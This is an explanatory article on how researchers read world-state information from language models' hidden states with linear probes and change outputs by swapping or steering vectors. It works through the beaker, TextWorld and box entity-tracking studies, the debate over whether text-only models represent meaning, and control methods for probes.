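# Reading and editing a language model's representation of the world to control what it writes

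## Hidden states, linear readouts and interventions

A language model is a computer program that continues text. As it processes a passage, it turns each word into a long list of numbers. These numbers carry, among other things, information about the situation in the passage, such as what a box contains, who works as a lawyer, or where a city is. Since 2021, researchers have recovered a good deal of this information with very simple formulas. They have also changed what the model writes by changing the numbers partway through the computation.

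*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) introduces its problem with an example much like the following, which is typical of the texts it uses. A room contains a chest, and the only thing in the chest is an old key. The player picks up the key. The chest is now empty, although no sentence states this. The change affects what can come next, since the player can now unlock a door with the key but cannot take an apple out of the chest.

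A model that avoids the apple may have learned only which words tend to follow which others, or it may compute, somewhere between input and output, that the chest is empty. "The chest is empty" is a proposition, a single claim about the world state (here, the situation in the room). A linguist might draw the world state as a diagram of objects joined by labelled lines. In the lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) pointed out that a neural network has nowhere to put such a diagram. It has only vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, so if the model represents the fact that the chest is empty while it runs, it must do so in vectors.

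### From text to vectors and back

A language model works on tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). For example, "chest" might be one token, while "unlocked" might be split into two. A table assigns each token in the model's vocabulary a starting vector, typically of several hundred to many thousand numbers. Each layer of the model in turn then updates these vectors. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

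Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer changes a hidden state by adding to it. Write $h_i^{l}$ for the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. Leaving out some rescaling, the account in Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, comes to two steps:

$$m_i = h_i^{l-1} + \text{Attention}(\text{hidden states of the tokens visible to } i)$$

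$$h_i^{l} = m_i + \text{FeedForward}(m_i)$$

Attention computes a weighted sum of linearly transformed hidden states from several tokens. The feed-forward step works on each token alone, so only attention can carry information from one token to another. Each step adds its output to the token's hidden state, which is why researchers also call the hidden state the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes it as a shared memory for all the layers.

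After the last layer $L$ comes the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary. It turns the final hidden state of the last token, $h_n^L$, into a list of scores $z$, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z = W_U\, h_n^{L}, \qquad P(\text{next token} = t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. What the model has computed about the chest can affect the next token only through hidden states, so they are the natural place to read and edit that information.

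A model's design determines which hidden state could hold the fact that the chest is empty. Li and colleagues used BART and T5, which are encoder-decoder models. An encoder first processes the whole input, with attention in both directions, and a separate decoder then writes the output from the encoder's vectors. The vector for "chest" in the first sentence can therefore reflect what happens in the last one.

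Decoder-only models, such as the GPT family, have no separate encoder. Attention at each token reaches only that token and earlier ones, so the vector for "chest" in the first sentence is the same whether or not anyone later picks up the key. The chest's emptiness can show up only from "You pick up the key" onwards, perhaps at the full stop or at the next mention of the chest, and an experimenter who looks at the wrong token will miss it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing such internal information, that the decoder-only design now predominates among state-of-the-art models. Andreas suggests applying the older encoder-decoder picture to these models by treating the computation up to the hidden states under study as the encoder and everything after them as the decoder.

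### Reading a hidden state with a linear map

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector: $f(h) = Wh + b$. When $b$ is zero the map is linear in the strict sense, but researchers in this area usually say "linear" for both. A linear readout recovers a piece of information from a hidden state with a map of this kind. The most common sort is the linear probe, which for a yes-or-no property looks like this:

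$$P(\text{the chest is empty} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a single number. The function $\sigma$ maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) uses a probe of this form at each layer to detect whether a hazard is present. For a question with more than two possible answers, the survey by Zhang and colleagues gives the general version, $\text{softmax}(Wh)$, with one row of $W$ per answer.

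To train the probe, a researcher runs the model on many short stories, stores one hidden state from each, and labels each story by whether the chest ends up empty. The researcher then fits $w$ and $b$ so that the probe's probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The model's weights stay fixed, and the researcher tests the probe on stories that weren't used to fit it.

If the hidden state had two numbers instead of thousands, with $h = (2, 1)$, $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = -1$, the score would be $1.2 + 0.8 - 1 = 1$. Since $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, the probe would give a 73% probability that the chest is empty. Moving $h$ along $w$ raises or lowers this probability, but moving it at right angles to $w$ leaves the probability the same, so $w$ is the probe's reading direction.

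Why restrict the probe to something so weak? A stronger reader might work out the answer for itself. Andreas makes this point about deep networks used as probes: a powerful one could learn to parse the story, and its success would then be evidence about the probe. A linear map can do much less. Suppose a lamp starts off and a story has two moments at which somebody may press its switch. The lamp ends up on if exactly one press happens. Suppose also that the hidden state merely recorded the two events, as $a$ and $c$, each 1 if the press happened and 0 if not. A linear probe with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ would then have to satisfy four conditions:

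$$b < 0, \qquad w_1 + b > 0, \qquad w_2 + b > 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + b < 0$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, but adding the first and last gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b < 0$. No weights satisfy both, so if a linear probe reads the lamp correctly, the hidden state already combines the two events. Real hidden states are messier, and even a network with random weights mixes its inputs in ways that can help a probe, so careful studies add controls.

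A second reason to prefer linear readouts is that later layers could easily use the information a linear probe recovers. The model's components first multiply a hidden state by matrices, and the unembedding is itself a linear map. However, Ferrando and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both stress that an accurate probe does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. A failed linear probe also does not show that the information is absent, since the model may hold it in a form that no single direction captures.

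### Three ways to change a hidden state

An intervention tests whether the model uses a piece of information. Researchers change the hidden state partway through the computation, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the output with that of an unmodified run. The model's weights don't change, so later runs are unaffected. Almost every intervention builds on one of the operations in the table below. The last two columns show the result of applying each operation to the toy vector $(2, 1)$ and the probe's new probability, which was originally 0.73.

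| Operation | Formula | New vector | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the hidden state | $h \leftarrow \tilde{h}$, here $\tilde{h} = (-1, 0.5)$ | $(-1, 0.5)$ | 0.23 |
| Add a vector | $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, here $\alpha = 3$, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ | $(3.8, 3.4)$ | 0.98 |
| Remove a component | $h \leftarrow h - (u \cdot h)\,u$, here $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ | $(0.8, -0.6)$ | 0.27 |

The replacement $\tilde{h}$ usually comes from a run on a different text. In an illustration by Ferrando and colleagues, copying an internal vector from one run into another changes the predicted word from "Italy" to "France". For the chest, one could run the encoder on a story in which you take the key and on another in which you leave it, then copy the vectors for "chest" from the first run into the second. An intervention that replaces one entity's or concept's representation with another's is a swap. A swap can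 replace the whole vector or only the component along a single direction $u$, using the other run's component along $u$.

Steering adds a fixed vector $v$ to the hidden state $h$, and the number $\alpha$ sets its strength. A common way to choose $v$ is to take the average hidden state over texts that have some property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. Another intervention removes the component of $h$ along a vector $u$ of length 1. A probe that reads that direction then outputs only its constant $b$.

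The shifts in the last column follow from arithmetic alone, so they would appear even if no later layer used that direction and the model's text stayed the same. A writing direction is one along which a change alters the output as intended, and the formulas do not guarantee that a reading direction is also a writing direction. Zhang and colleagues warn that a steering vector may overlap with the directions of other concepts and so cause off-target effects, which are unintended changes to facts, entities or text quality. Ferrando and colleagues add that crude replacements, such as a vector of zeros or random noise, can push a model into states that no real text would produce, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works.

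### Can a system trained only on text represent what the text is about?

Much of the interest in these methods goes back to an argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) by Bender and Koller (2020) against the claim that language models understand language. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation, the set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent that a speaker can use $e$ to evoke. Intents concern something outside language. A model trained to predict text has only the expressions to learn from, and they argue that these do not contain enough signal to recover the pairs. They conclude that such a system "has a priori no way to learn meaning".

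Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only reply with a stock compliment, because it cannot connect "rope" or "coconut" with any object. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot help. Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a model of the time, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

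Today's models would do far better with the bear example, which weakens the prediction about behaviour. It does not settle the argument, because many of these models also train on images and human feedback, and Bender and Koller allowed that such data could supply some meaning. They also considered the reply that hidden states are a kind of meaning. They answered that these vectors capture similarity between words, which only weakly reflects meaning, and that the vectors lack an interpretation linking them to the world.

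Other researchers have disputed the premises. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out three replies. Piantadosi and Hill hold that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model may inherit reference from the community whose writing it learned from, much as people can refer to Peano without having met him. Pavlick thinks the question is empirical and should be answered by studying the representations themselves. In a 2022 survey of people in the field, roughly half said that a model trained only on text could gain some non-trivial understanding of language. Others hold that no finding about hidden states could help show that a model grasps meaning. In the Wittgensteinian view of *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), meaning belongs to human practices, and a richer internal world model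 brings a system no closer to it.

Probes and interventions can address the narrower question of whether a model's internal states represent things outside language, but they cannot decide between these theories of meaning. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) separates this narrower question from the question of understanding. Li and colleagues had this sort of evidence in mind when they called their paper "an empirical response" to Bender and Koller.

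*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) tested the hypothesis that a model trained only to predict the next token does not model what programs do. Jin and Rinard trained a transformer on 500,000 short programs that move a robot around a grid. Before each program, the text gave five pairs of starting and final grids, but never the grids in between. The hypothesis predicted that probes could not recover those intermediate states from the model's hidden states, but they partly recovered them. Averaged over the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle, a linear probe scored 63.2% and a small two-layer network 82.3%. The gap shows that a weak probe can miss information in the hidden states, but the stronger probe may also have computed part of the answer itself. Jin and Rinard tested that possibility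 with a further control.

The result counts against the idea that next-token training yields only surface statistics. It counts less against Bender and Koller's argument. Jin and Rinard's training text includes many sample inputs and outputs, whereas Bender and Koller's programming example was a model trained on Java code without any. They conceded that a learner able to interpret such samples would have partial access to meaning.

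Williams requires that a language model exploit the match between its hidden states and the world, in a way that explains its success at a task. A readable match is not enough, because such matches are easy to find and any one may be a coincidence or a by-product of some purely linguistic pattern. For example, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues against the octopus argument on the grounds that a linear map can carry word vectors from a language model onto vectors from an image model. The map shows that the two sets of vectors share a structure, but not whether the language model uses it.

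In the chest example, two results together would support the claim. First, a probe should detect that the chest is empty in new stories, and do so better than it could from the words alone or from an untrained network. Second, editing the hidden states to make the chest empty should stop the model from writing about taking things out of it, while leaving the rest of the story intact. A probe that did no better than those comparisons would count against the claim. An edit with no effect on the text would be weaker evidence against it, since the experimenter may have chosen the wrong token, layer or direction.

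## Reading the state of a situation described in text

Li and colleagues ran a probe on texts about beakers of liquid and on transcripts of a text adventure game, and tested the edit on the beaker texts. To train the probe, they first had to determine which propositions were true after each sentence. They did this using ideas from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics that treats a sentence as an instruction to update what a listener knows.

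### How one sentence changes many propositions

In this scheme, a situation specifies every property and relation of every object, so each proposition is either true or false in it. A text rarely narrows the possibilities to a single situation. The information state is the set of situations compatible with the text so far. A proposition is true in an information state if it holds in all of its situations, false if it holds in none, and undetermined if it holds in only some.

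Suppose the only open questions about the room are whether the key is in the chest ($K$), whether an apple is in the chest ($A$) and whether the door is locked ($D$). Before the text begins there are eight situations, one for each combination of answers. "The only thing in the chest is an old key" leaves two of them (a bar means "not"):

$$\{\,K\bar{A}D,\;\; K\bar{A}\bar{D}\,\}$$

The sentence has no word for apples, yet $A$ is now false. $D$ is still undetermined because it is true in one of the two situations and false in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Semantics* (2010) illustrates this kind of elimination with the game Mastermind, where the feedback on three guesses cuts 24 possible codes to six, then two, then one.

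"You pick up the key" does more than eliminate. It changes $K$ in both remaining situations, much as a line of a computer program overwrites a variable, a comparison that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also draws:

$$\{\,\bar{K}\bar{A}D,\;\; \bar{K}\bar{A}\bar{D}\,\}$$

"The chest is empty" is now true in both. This follows only from the two sentences together, because the sentence about picking up the key doesn't establish whether the chest contains anything else.

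A probe can score well without reading an information state. It may instead rely on shared words. For example, "You close the chest" overlaps more with "the chest is closed" than with "the chest is not open", although it implies both. Or it may rely on background knowledge. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) points out that eggs often end up in a bowl, so a model could predict where the eggs are without following the recipe.

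### Beakers and rooms

Alchemy, the first of Li and colleagues' two datasets, consists of instructions that people wrote for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in seven beakers. An earlier research project had recorded the true contents of every beaker after each instruction. Li and colleagues added a description of the starting contents before the instructions, always in the same form (e.g. "the first beaker has 2 green"). Because this description is complete and every instruction has exactly one outcome, the information state always contains a single situation. There were 3,657 examples for training and 245 for testing.

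TextWorld is a program that generates text games. Each transcript describes a room and then alternates between the player's commands and the game's responses. Li and colleagues collected 4,000 transcripts from 79 game worlds for training and 500 from nine others for testing. They used one perfect player and two that mixed in random moves. The propositions cover properties such as "open" and relations such as "in".

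The labels for TextWorld are less clean. The game engine supplies every true proposition, but a player who has never entered the kitchen cannot know what is in it. Li and colleagues therefore trained a separate BART model to predict the true and false propositions from a transcript. They labelled a proposition "unknown" wherever this model was unsure, so the label depends on a network's confidence rather than a logical derivation. They accepted that the model would learn regularities shared by many game worlds, as an experienced player would. Some "known" facts may therefore be background knowledge that the transcript never establishes.

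They fine-tuned BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million parameters) to continue these texts. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrow set of texts after pretraining, which is general training on large text collections. They then froze the models and trained the probes on the encoder's vectors.

### A probe in three parts

The simplest design would train a separate probe for every proposition. Li and colleagues instead fed the proposition into the probe as a vector, so that one set of weights could serve for all of them. The proposition embedder makes this vector by writing the proposition as a sentence, running it through the same encoder $E$ and averaging over the tokens:

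$$\text{embed}(\varphi) = \text{mean}\big(E(\text{"the first beaker has 2 green"})\big)$$

A localizer, $\text{loc}$, selects the hidden states to examine. For Alchemy, it averages the vectors of the eight tokens in the beaker's opening description. That description comes before any instruction, but an encoder's vectors for it can still reflect what happens to the beaker later. For TextWorld, the localizer averages the vectors from every mention of the object, or of both objects if the proposition is a relation.

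The classifier compares the two vectors. For a beaker $b$ in Alchemy it finds the amount $v$ and colour $c$ whose proposition best matches a linearly transformed hidden state:

$$(\hat{v}, \hat{c}) = \arg\max_{v,\,c}\;\; \text{embed}(b \text{ has } v\; c)\cdot\big(W\,\text{loc}(b) + \beta\big)$$

It labels the winning proposition true and all others about that beaker false. TextWorld needs a third label, so the classifier there has one matrix per label and takes the highest score:

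$$\text{score}_k(\varphi) = \text{embed}(\varphi)^{\top}\, W_k\, \text{loc}(\varphi) + \beta_k, \qquad k \in \{\text{true},\ \text{false},\ \text{unknown}\}$$

For any fixed proposition, both formulas are affine in the hidden state. However, the probe's accuracy also depends on the embedder. When Li and colleagues replaced the sentence vectors with hand-built features (the beaker's position and the units of each colour, passed through a small trained network), BART's score on individual beakers fell from 75.0% to 45.7%. So the hidden states align much better with the model's own encoding of a sentence about the beaker than with a plain list of amounts.

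### What the probe recovered

Li and colleagues report two scores. Entity exact match is the share of objects or pairs of objects for which the probe labels every proposition correctly. State exact match is much stricter, since it is the share of texts for which the probe gets everything right. If the probe labeled each of seven beakers correctly 75.5% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get only $0.755^7 \approx 14\%$ of whole states right.

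| Percent correct | Alchemy: beakers | Alchemy: whole states | TextWorld: entities | TextWorld: whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5, pretraining only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| BART, pretraining only | 69.3 | 1.1 | 91.1 | 23.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
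| Always guess "no change" | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Always guess the most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The models' entity scores are less impressive than they look because simple rules also score high. In Alchemy, a rule that ignores every instruction gets 62.7% of the beakers right, about 13 points below T5. In TextWorld, always guessing each entity's most frequent final state gets 81.8%. Scoring whole states separates the models from the simple rules much better, since no rule gets more than a tenth of them right.

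The middle rows show that most of the information the probe reads comes from pretraining on ordinary text. A model trained only on the beaker texts, with no pretraining, did no better on individual beakers than a network with random weights. T5 with pretraining alone came within two points of the full model.

On Alchemy, the BART probe was wrong about 44.6% of the beakers whose contents had changed, compared with 13.3% of those whose contents had not changed. Its error rate rose from 11.3% after one instruction to 33.4% after four. When it was wrong, it predicted "empty" 63.2% of the time and the beaker's starting contents the rest of the time. In TextWorld, its error rate was highest for directions, such as whether the kitchen is east of the bedroom (11.8%), even though the layout is the same in every game. It was wrong about whether something is open only 0.04% of the time.

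A linear probe may also miss much of the information in the encoder's vectors. Li and colleagues trained a full BART decoder to write out the final state from these vectors, and it correctly produced 53.5% of whole Alchemy states, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. It produced none correctly when given vectors from an untrained encoder. As with Jin and Rinard's two-layer probe, the decoder may have computed part of the answer itself.

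### Does the state of an object sit at its own name?

In the Alchemy dataset, the model encodes a beaker's initial state mainly in the words that describe that beaker. Li and colleagues found this by training a separate probe on each token of the opening descriptions. The most accurate probes used tokens from the beaker's own description, especially the colour word. Probes on tokens from other beakers' descriptions barely beat the 32.4% accuracy of always guessing the most frequent state.

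In a simple control task in TextWorld, the probe received hidden states for the wrong object, such as those for "old key" when it had to predict whether the chest was open. These vectors should not have helped, but they helped almost as much as the right ones. T5's entity score fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%, and BART's from 91.3% to 88.9%. BART's score on whole states stayed at 50.2%.

One explanation is that a transcript's facts are spread over all the objects it mentions. Another is that the probe hardly needs the hidden state. It also receives the proposition, and some propositions are true in every game, such as that the chest drawer is in the bedroom. A probe can memorize these answers and score well whatever vector it gets, so a drop of one or two points is weak evidence either way about where the facts are located.

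### Emptying a beaker by splicing vectors

Li and colleagues made the edit by swapping representations between two runs of the encoder. They used machine-written instructions so that a program could check the results, and they fine-tuned the models on text of the same kind.

1. They wrote two texts with identical opening descriptions. One ended with an instruction to drain everything from beaker 1, the other with an instruction to drain everything from beaker 2.
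2. They ran the encoder on each text. The opening words are the same, but their vectors differ because the final instructions do.
3. They took all the vectors from the first run and replaced those for the description of beaker 2 with the ones from the second run.
4. They let the decoder write the next instruction from this mixture.

The encoder had processed no text that left both beakers empty. But if the decoder relies on the spliced vectors, it should now avoid writing instructions to drain, pour or mix either beaker.

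| Percent of generated instructions (BART / T5) | Fit the text in which beaker 1 is empty | Fit the text in which beaker 2 is empty | Fit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors from the first run | 96.2 / 93.0 | 21.6 / 40.8 | 20.4 / 37.9 |
| Vectors from the second run | 24.1 / 37.9 | 87.7 / 87.2 | 16.1 / 29.1 |
| Spliced vectors | 86.7 / 86.8 | 64.8 / 84.5 | 57.7 / 75.4 |

After the splice, T5 treated beaker 2 as empty almost as reliably as when the text itself had emptied it (84.5% against 87.2%). The splice worked less well in BART (64.8% against 87.7%), perhaps because some of the information BART's decoder uses is in vectors that were not copied, such as those of the final instruction. In both models, the splice also made the decoder's output somewhat less consistent with the state of beaker 1.

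This is stronger evidence than any probe score, because the decoder's behaviour changed. What exactly the copied vectors held is another matter.

### The trouble with draining

Kim and Schuster reanalyzed the Alchemy results by difficulty. Of all the beaker states in the test, 62.7% were easy because they were the same as at the start. Another 24.9%, in which a beaker that had held liquid ended up empty, were also easy, since an instruction like "Drain the fourth beaker" gives the answer no matter what was in it. For the remaining 12.4%, the probe would have to combine an instruction with the beaker's earlier contents, as when one unit of green is poured into a beaker that already holds two. The probe was correct on 86.8% of the easy cases and 3.1% of the hard ones.

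The 3.1% is damaging because it means the linear probe almost never recovered the result of a pour or a mixture. Most of its success on changed beakers came from ones that had been emptied. The low score may not reflect poor tracking alone, since Alchemy also requires addition and knowing that red and green make brown. The hidden states may also hold the answer in a form that a linear map cannot recover, although the decoder's 53.5% again combines results for easy and hard beakers.

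For TextWorld, Kim and Schuster calculated that always giving the most common answer from the training data is right 88.5% of the time, more than the 81.8% in Li and colleagues' table. T5's 96.9% is a real but modest gain over 88.5%.

Their stronger objection is to the swap, in which every edit copied vectors from a text where somebody drained a beaker completely. The experiment therefore shows that the word "drain" changes the correct beaker's vectors and that the decoder responds to the change, but not that the vectors represent the beaker's contents in general. Showing this would require copying vectors from a text in which, say, a pour brings beaker 2 up to three units of green, then checking that the model treats the beaker as holding three.

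Given this objection, the finding still holds, but more narrowly. A list of co-occurring words would not attach "empty" to the correct beaker out of seven at words that come before the instruction. But this task is easier than the one in the chest example, where emptiness follows only from combining two sentences.

*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, a doctoral thesis (Toshniwal, 2022), tests whether the model's output is consistent with the state. It uses the same BART setup and 100 Alchemy contexts. For each context, the model ranks 100 candidate instructions, only some of which are possible given the contents of the beakers. BART's top choice was possible 48% of the time. Choosing at random gives 45.56%, with a standard deviation of 4.65 points, so BART performed at chance. Toshniwal concluded that the model either does not capture the state or does not use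 it.

That model scored at chance, yet BART in the swap experiment avoided a drained beaker 96.2% of the time. The tests differ in at least two ways. The swap experiment used machine-written text, on which the probe also does better (88.2% of beakers, against 75.0% on the human instructions). And its score depended on a beaker emptied in the last sentence, while Toshniwal's candidates could be wrong about any of the seven. The two results are compatible if BART detects a recent draining and little else.

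The same architecture can do much better with different training. In the published version of this work, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022), in *Baked-in State Probing*, trained BART on two tasks at once, predicting the next instruction and writing out the current contents of every beaker. A number $p$ sets the balance between the two errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{state}} + (1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}$$

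This model wrote out the state of individual beakers correctly 92.2% of the time and the whole state correctly 57.8% of the time. The instruction it ranked highest was possible 70% of the time, compared with 74% for a variant that sometimes wrote out the state immediately before the next instruction.

Toshniwal's phrase "either does not capture or does not use" covers two separate faults. A model may fail to work out the state of a situation, or it may work out the state but fail to use it. Fixing one fault may not help with the other. Li's 2023 thesis, *Measuring and Manipulating State Representations in Neural Language Models*, describes a procedure for telling them apart. When a model failed to work out the state, training it on state descriptions helped. In some cases, 500 descriptions improved coherence as much as 1,000 to 9,000 ordinary training examples.

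### Boxes without shortcuts

Kim and Schuster also built a test without the loopholes they had found. Seven boxes hold up to three objects each, drawn from 100 everyday nouns, and up to twelve operations put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. No operation empties a box outright, and an object's name gives no clue to which box it is in. The model has to list a box's exact contents. Because the test measures only behaviour, success would not show how the model keeps track of the objects. If the model failed, that would show that whatever its hidden states hold is not reaching the output.

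GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated the starting contents. Of the models in the main comparison, only GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline that guesses among the objects mentioned together with the box. It still gave the exact contents in more than a quarter of cases after seven operations on the same box. T5 became nearly perfect when Kim and Schuster fine-tuned it on the task. Even when the training examples used entirely different wording from the test, it got about half of the boxes whose contents had changed right. T5 with random starting weights learned little beyond answering that the box was empty, so success depended on pretraining, as it had for Li and colleagues' probe.

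Kim and Schuster suspected that GPT-3.5 could track entities because it had trained on a large amount of computer code, where keeping track of variables matters. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, compared pairs of open models that differ mainly in extra training on code. The code-trained model usually did better, clearly so in the larger Llama 2 models and in DeepSeek, while extra training on mathematics made little difference. An overall average can mislead, because a model may do well only on boxes that no operation has touched. The original 7-billion-parameter Llama model was right about those boxes 97.9% of the time, and about the rest 4.3% of the time. The best model tested, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama tuned to follow instructions, reached 64.9% on the boxes that had changed.

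Box puzzles are not much like ordinary reading. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, argue that the puzzles test a kind of program execution, and they instead used short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. The 48 people they tested named an object's final location correctly 75.3% of the time, and chose it from two options 79.3% of the time. In the equivalent two-option test for models, an answer is correct if the model gives the right location a higher probability than a wrong one. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5%, close to chance, at 70 million parameters to the human level at 410 million and 89.6% at 12 billion. Two models of about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Using made-up words for the objects did not disrupt the models' performance, which is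 evidence against background knowledge as the explanation.

This result contrasts sharply with the failure of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, but the tasks are very different. Choosing between two places is easier than listing the exact contents of a box, and the last sentence that mentions an object may often reveal where it is. The human scores also come from people who had 40 seconds to read and could not look back, whereas a transformer can attend to any earlier word. Kim and Schuster had no trouble with their own box task when they could reread the text.

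A good score on the boxes can hide a shortcut as well. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that models which gather the facts about a box only when the text asks about it tend to treat a removed object as gone from everywhere. In Kim and Schuster's data this is harmless, because no two boxes ever contain the same kind of object. So Tang and colleagues wrote cases in which it does harm, and counted how often the model wrongly dropped the object:

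| Test case | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0, when the hat is in Box 3. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The hat example is a slightly unfair test, since a person might also be unsure how to interpret an instruction to remove something that isn't there. The pill example doesn't have this problem. The text puts a pill in Box 3 and nobody touches it, yet the 70-billion-parameter model left it out more than a quarter of the time.

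## What the success of a linear probe shows

An accurate probe does not establish on its own that a model represents a property. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The probe read the answer from the hidden state and did not learn to work it out from other things stored there.
2. No surface cue, such as which word the hidden state belongs to, gives the answer away.
3. The accuracy carries over to kinds of text that the probe did not train on.

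Kim and Schuster, for example, objected that the word "drain" gave away most of the answers in the beaker probe. Researchers have built a separate check for each of these failures, but none of the checks shows whether the model uses the information. Testing that requires an intervention.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their hidden states came from ELMo, an early language model, and their probes assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison they made up a control task. Each word in the vocabulary received one of the 45 tags at random and kept it in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Nothing about grammar predicts these tags. A probe can succeed only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the difference between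 the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear one on the real task, but it can memorize almost any assignment of tags to the vocabulary, so the gain means little. Even the linear probe gets 71% of the arbitrary tags right.

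Selectivity also changes how to interpret a comparison with an untrained network. In Hewitt and Liang's tests, a linear probe for part of speech scored 96.3% on an untrained network run over ELMo's word vectors and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the second layer, so the small gap in accuracy is weak evidence that training taught that layer almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that the untrained network leaves each word's identity easy to read, and a word's identity usually determines its part of speech. The second layer makes the word harder to identify, so an equally accurate probe there must rely on other information.

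Selectivity is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, presents it as a baseline for probes. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured it at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models. For several properties, selectivity rose and then levelled off, while the training loss was most sensitive to the corresponding directions early in training. A probe's score over time is therefore a poor guide to when training was shaping the property.

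*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that a probe's accuracy on random tags comes only from the probe itself. Its method, which gives the model the probing task as a prompt, scored 74.48% on random tags. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. Low selectivity may therefore reflect the hidden states as well as the probe.

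Random tags also guard only against memorized words. If a probe might rely on some other cue, the control has to preserve that cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's written reasoning would produce the correct answer in another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but breaks any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled controls. The average margin was about 0.28 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.26 for a slightly smaller Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores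 1.

### Changing what the commands mean

These controls would not detect a probe that computes the state of the world itself instead of reading it from the hidden states. In Jin and Rinard's robot experiment, the hidden states might have stored only the list of commands, and a strong probe might have learned to compute their effects. Jin and Rinard (2024) test for this in *Latent Causal Probing* by changing the meanings of the commands.

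The researchers keep the language model unchanged and train a new probe on labels computed from an imaginary world. In that world, "turn right" turns the robot left, "turn left" moves it forward and "move" turns it right. A probe given only the list of commands could work out either set of labels equally well. If the true labels are easier to read from the model's internal states, the model must have added something that it learned from the real grids.

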